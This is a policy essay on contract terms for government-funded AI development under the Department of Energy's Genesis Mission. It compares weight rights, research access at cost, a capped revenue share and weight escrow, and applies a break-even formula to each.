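According to Wagner's *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), any company that takes money from the main Genesis research call, even as a university's partner, must negotiate an other transaction agreement with the Department of Energy. The company also signs a project agreement with its partners, which often include a national laboratory. The department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) provides templates for both.

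The patent terms in the July version follow the Bayh-Dole Act. The company keeps its inventions, subject to the government's use licence and march-in right.

The terms on models are newer. The templates define an "AI Artifact" to include a model's architecture, parameters and weights. One template treats these artifacts as data, which settles by contract a classification that the ordinary grant rules leave open. The sample milestones also require the company to deliver a working model for use on the "American science cloud", so the department would not have to argue later that it was entitled to one.

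The 2025 law behind the science cloud provided $150 million and requires the department to offer the resulting models to scientists through the cloud (ETO AGORA, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*). The legal definition of the cloud, which CustomsMobile reproduces, covers government, academic and private computing programmes. A company might therefore meet the requirement by serving the model from a private cloud without publishing its weights.

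Each award uses one of two sets of data terms. Under the open terms, the government may use, publish and share everything the company delivers, for any purpose. If the company works with a national laboratory on an open project, they also agree to release what they produce, including model weights, under an open-source licence.

Under the proprietary terms, the company can stop the government from disclosing curated data and model data to outsiders for a fixed period. Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026), which passes the same terms to subcontractors of a physics laboratory near Chicago, limits the period to five years unless the department allows longer. After that the government has unlimited rights. During the protected period, the company cannot withhold a summary report, general performance results or research data that appears in its publications.

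These terms apply to what the partners make during the project. A model the company already owned is "background". The partners may use it free for the project, but the company can revoke that licence, and they need a new licence to keep using the model afterwards. A frontier developer could therefore lend its strongest model to a laboratory for three years without giving up any lasting rights over it.

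The hardest case is an existing model that the partners train further on laboratory data. The department leaves its ownership to negotiation and offers three options:

- The partner that did the training owns the new weights, subject to the licence on the original model.
- The partners own the new weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights.

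Joint ownership may be worth less than it appears, because the new file still contains the original model and the laboratory would need the company's permission to keep using it. The partners also negotiate who will run the finished model for outside users.

One term would be very expensive for a frontier developer. For two years after a proprietary project ends, the company needs the department's approval before it gives foreign-controlled organisations access to non-public results. Open-source releases are exempt, so the company could release its model openly to anyone but would need approval to license the weights privately to a French hospital. The templates do not make clear whether selling the model's answers over the internet counts as giving access. If it does, no developer with many foreign customers would train its main commercial model under this agreement.

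The Department of Energy has already softened one term. Its first version, from March 2026, required a company to guarantee that the data it used infringed nobody's rights. By July, the company had to guarantee this only to the best of its knowledge, after reasonable diligence. This matters to AI companies because courts are still deciding how copyright applies to training data.

### Seven choices

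The Genesis templates cover scientific models that a company and a laboratory build together. The table compares the templates with what a clause for a commercial frontier model would have to settle.

| Choice | Genesis templates | What a frontier clause must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Delivery of the agreed work; one of four grounds for march-in | An event that outsiders can verify, such as a model going on sale |
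| Thing covered | Inventions, data and models from the project | Whether later models count |
| Beneficiaries | The government, its laboratories and scientists on the science cloud | Who qualifies, and who decides |
| Price | Free for the government; not set for others | A formula that an accountant can check |
| Duration | Permanent government licence; secrecy for up to about five years | An end date, and duties that continue if one side leaves early |
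| Audit | Project records, until three years after the final report | Proof of compliance that does not expose the model |
| Penalty | Withheld payments, termination, or loss of patents after manufacturing abroad | A remedy that matters to a company with billions in revenue |

What the clause covers affects all its other terms. Patent licences and code help only people who can train their own models. Weights are useful to far more people, but misuse of them also does the most damage. Access through the developer's own interface lets people use the model while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can also end that access, so the clause has to specify how long it must continue and how much use it must allow.

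Research funding penalties, such as withholding the last instalment, are too small to worry a frontier developer. Under the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), companies could together receive up to 20% of a project's requested budget. That is at most $3 million in a $15 million project, and the companies must also pay at least 20% of the cost of their own research.

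Either side can end a Genesis agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The data terms survive termination, so the government keeps its licence to whatever it has received. A promise of continuing access would also have to survive termination, or the developer could cancel it with a month's notice.

### Access at cost for public researchers

A clause on access could read:

> For five years, the developer will let public researchers use every model it sells to the public, from the day the model goes on sale. Public researchers are staff and students of accredited non-profit universities, public hospitals and public laboratories who intend to publish their results. They will pay what the computing costs, as an independent accountant calculates it each year, and never more than half the public price. The developer will reserve capacity for them worth $20 million a year at the public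 price. Its normal safety rules apply. Each year it will publish how many people applied, how long they waited and how much they used. If it does not meet their requests up to the reserved amount, it will pay twice the shortfall into a fund that buys computing time for them. These duties continue even if either side ends the funding agreement.

The quantity matters as much as the price, as CEPI's first agreement with Moderna showed. Researchers cannot see the developer's costs, but they can check whether they are charged more than the limit of half the public price. A fixed discount, like the one Anthropic gives federal agencies, would be even simpler.

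This clause works well when new models come out quickly, because it covers each one from its first day without a petition or hearing. Researchers who need to repeat an experiment would also want the old version, so a funder might ask the developer to keep each model running for a year after it leaves the market. That would cost more, because the developer would have to reserve chips for a model few people use. The clause would not cover a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

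The weights stay with the developer, so the clause adds little risk of theft. A rival could misuse a researcher's account to collect answers for training its own model, but it could do the same with an ordinary paid account.

The main way the state could misuse the clause is through the list of eligible researchers. Officials in a dispute with a university, as the Trump administration has been with Harvard, could try to remove it from the list. Basing eligibility on accreditation makes this harder but not impossible, because a government can also pressure accreditors. The developer's safety rules still apply, so a defence agency could not buy access at the research price for a use the developer forbids.

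### A capped revenue share

> Once the developer's yearly revenue from AI passes $1 billion, it will pay the funder 0.5% of that revenue every quarter. Payments end when they total three times the support, or after ten years. The developer's outside auditor will certify the figures. Anyone who buys the company or its models takes over the duty to pay. Late payments carry interest at 10% a year. The funder may not reduce or cancel a payment in return for any decision about the developer's models.

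Payments are based on all AI revenue, so nobody has to work out which sales came from the funded research. If the support was $200 million, the developer would owe at most $600 million. A company with Anthropic's recent revenue of $17 billion a quarter would pay $85 million a quarter and reach the limit in a little over seven quarters. A company with steady revenue of $2 billion a year would pay $100 million in ten years, half the support it received.

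Replacing a model doesn't change the payments, so the clause works well even when models are replaced quickly. It also adds little risk of theft, because the auditor needs the accounts but not the weights. Misuse by the state is a greater concern, though the $600 million limit gives officials only a small reason to go easy on the developer. A more direct danger is that officials would offer to forgive the debt if the company dropped a restriction on military use. The last sentence of the clause would prevent an open bargain of this kind, but probably not an unwritten one.

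### A copy of the weights in escrow

Escrow means that an independent third party holds something and releases it only if a stated event occurs. Business customers have long used it for source code, in case a software supplier fails. A version for weights could read:

> Within ten days of selling a model that the support helped to train, the developer will deposit an encrypted copy of the weights, and the software needed to run them, with a custodian that neither side controls. The custodian will keep it offline. It may release the copy only if the developer has closed, or has stopped serving public researchers for 30 days without offering an equal replacement. An interruption does not count if a government ordered it or the developer needed it to fix a danger. An arbitrator will decide within 14 days whether the condition is met. The copy will go to a named public laboratory, which may run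 it for the users who lost access but may not pass it on, retrain it, or use it for military, police or surveillance work. The custodian will destroy each copy after two years. A developer that fails to make a deposit must repay the support.

The triggers all concern continuity of service. The clause does not penalise high prices or give competitors access, which limits the developer's possible loss. Genesis takes almost the opposite approach to a company in financial trouble. If the department decides that the trouble creates an unmanageable risk of a transfer to a country such as China, all access and rights under the proprietary terms end at once. Each approach suits its purpose, but a funder using both would need to say which takes precedence. US bankruptcy law protects an existing licence better than the promise of a future one, so the laboratory's licence should take effect at signing,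 with its use delayed until release.

Under this wording, a release could happen about six weeks after the service stopped. In a march-in case, the fixed periods alone take about nine months, and fact-finding adds to that. Six weeks is fast enough to matter for a model with a useful life of a year. The laboratory would also need chips to run the model and software that still worked. The custodian can test a deposit only by loading it, which requires decrypting the weights.

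The most serious weakness is theft. Every extra copy gives a foreign intelligence service another target, and a custodian is unlikely to match the security of a leading developer. Splitting the key among several people would help, but somebody has to combine the parts for a test or a release. A safer version would avoid the deposit. Some developers already sell their models through large cloud companies, and the clause could require the cloud company to keep the model running for researchers if the developer failed. This would create no new copy, but researchers would depend on the cloud company.

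The sentence about government orders is meant to keep the state from triggering the clause itself. Without it, a government could order a model off the market, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's, wait a month and then collect the weights. The ban on military and police use has a similar purpose, but it would be hard to enforce against a government that already had the weights. Protection would then depend mostly on whether the courts and the staff of the public laboratory holding the weights were willing to object.

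### When is it worth signing?

A developer's decision can be written as a formula. It should sign if

**V > p × L + C**

V is the value of the support to the developer, p is the probability that the funder uses the clause, L is the developer's loss if it does, and C is the cost of compliance, such as audits and lawyers.

Suppose the support is worth $200 million and releasing the weights would cost the developer $10 billion. Ignoring compliance costs, the developer breaks even when p, the chance that it will have to release the weights, is 2% ($200 million divided by $10 billion). A developer that thinks the chance is higher should refuse. The table shows how the break-even probability changes with other assumptions.

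| Value of support | Loss if used | Cost of compliance | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $10 billion | None | 0.02% |
| $200 million | $10 billion | None | 2% |
| $200 million | $10 billion | $50 million | 1.5% |
| $200 million | $1 billion | None | 20% |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | None | 10% |

The first row uses the amount on record for each of three Pentagon awards in 2025. Almost any doubt about the government's intentions would outweigh that amount.

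Under escrow, the developer can also suffer the loss without a release, if the deposited copy is stolen. If the extra copy added a 0.5% chance of theft, and theft cost the same $10 billion, the developer would face an expected loss of $50 million from the day of the deposit. That equals the compliance cost in the third row and likewise lowers the break-even chance of release to 1.5%.

Developers have little evidence for estimating p. Agencies have refused all of the dozen or so march-in requests, but a dozen refusals are too few to show that the chance is below 2%. If each request had a 5% chance of success, twelve refusals in a row would still happen about 54% of the time. Very few inventions have ever attracted a request, which lowers the risk for an ordinary patent, but a frontier model would attract far more attention. Companies also have reason to raise their estimates because the administration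 has threatened Harvard's patents and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

A funder can therefore gain more by limiting the developer's loss, L, than by promising to use the clause rarely. The contract can limit the loss, but the probability of use depends on officials who may not yet be in office. If the laboratory may run the released model only for existing users, and the loss falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, the developer can accept ten times the chance that the clause is used. The vague NIH pricing clause left companies unsure of both the probability and the loss.

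Access at cost passes the test easily, even though the clause is certain to apply. With $20 million of capacity a year, the developer would give up at most about $100 million over five years, or half of a $200 million award, provided its public price covers its costs.

Under a revenue share, the developer pays only if it succeeds. If payments are limited to three times the support, and ignoring the delay in payment, a developer should sign only if it puts its chance of reaching the limit below one in three. Delay makes the terms more attractive. For a start-up whose investors expect 20% a year, $3 due in five years is worth about $1.21 today, which raises the break-even chance to about 83%. The companies most confident of early success would still refuse, leaving the funder with a weaker group of developers. A lower limit would reduce this problem but also the funder's income.

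The formula also leaves out the chance that other governments will ask for the same condition once a developer accepts it from one, so the developer can lose more than it would under that contract alone. It leaves out principle too, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms suggests that principle matters.

### Which support gives a funder bargaining power?

Support is worth as much to a developer as the developer would lose without it, which can differ greatly from what the support costs the government. Money is the easiest kind of support to replace, because the leading developers can raise far more from investors and customers than any research agency offers. In the Genesis Mission, they are giving more than they could receive. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 companies committed $2.4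 billion in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. If every project in the department's research call gave its companies the full 20%, they would share about $59 million, less than a third of what OpenAI alone promised.

Most of the Department of Energy's money goes to other kinds of organisation. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger projects worth $159 million, averaging about $13 million each. Their leaders include MIT, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Conditions on these awards can shape scientific models, but they give the department no leverage over the companies that make the strongest general models.

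| Support | Could a leading developer replace it? | A condition that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash awards and computing credits | Easily | Reporting, or a modest amount of research access |
| A site with enough electricity | Often only after a long wait | Computing power reserved for public research, and security standards |
| Unpublished national-laboratory data | No, though its value to a general model is unproven | Access at cost to models trained on it |
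| Large shared machines | Yes, though smaller developers could not | Release of the weights, after safety tests |

Suppose a federal site lets a developer open a data centre a year early, and the extra year is worth $1 billion to the developer. The lease may cost the government very little, but it raises the break-even probability from 2% to 10%, as in the last row of the earlier table. The government also keeps its bargaining power after signing a lease, because the developer needs the site every day and the threat of ending the lease stays credible. Renewal gives the government a chance to update the terms.

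Once a developer has trained a model on the laboratories' records, the government cannot take back what the model has learned, so the department would have to settle the price of access and the rights to the resulting model before sharing any data. It could also keep the data on its own machines and let the developer train there, which would give the department some control over the model's weights as well.

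Offering shared computing gives a funder bargaining power mainly over smaller developers, such as Sarvam in India. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments would welcome extra capacity but would not give up its weights to get it.

### Who wants such conditions, and who objects?

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then mostly at Oxford, proposed a "windfall clause", a voluntary promise by AI developers to give away part of any profits that were large compared with the world economy. The proposal relied on companies agreeing early, while such profits seemed remote and the promise cost them little. Thomas Woodson's repayment scheme would attach a similar duty to research funding.

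Conditions attached to leases of federal land have come closest to being used. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres on terms that included protecting model weights and letting the government assess the models for security risks. President Trump revoked the order that July, before any developer had signed a lease under it. The order showed that a government was willing to ask for safety conditions in exchange for land and power, but it is not known whether developers would have agreed to them.

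Escrow has no comparable history. No government is known to have required it for model weights as a condition of research funding.

The objections come mainly from people who advise or represent recipients. Wagner's law firm, Covington, warned companies that the flexible Genesis agreements let the department claim broad rights to use new inventions and require domestic manufacture, and that these terms matter more when AI is involved. It advised them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks before agreeing. Contractors raised similar objections to the broad licence in GSA's March draft, and the Bayh-Dole Coalition opposes repayment clauses.

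These warnings have not kept companies away from Genesis. The department published its first sample terms a month before applications closed, and 157 companies still took part in the 278 projects it selected. This is reasonable evidence that companies will accept a government licence and march-in rights over new work, although the department selected the projects before the final negotiations and some companies may have dropped out since. It is weak evidence about frontier developers, which have the most to lose, because the templates protect the models they already own and they have not yet had to decide whether to put those models at risk.
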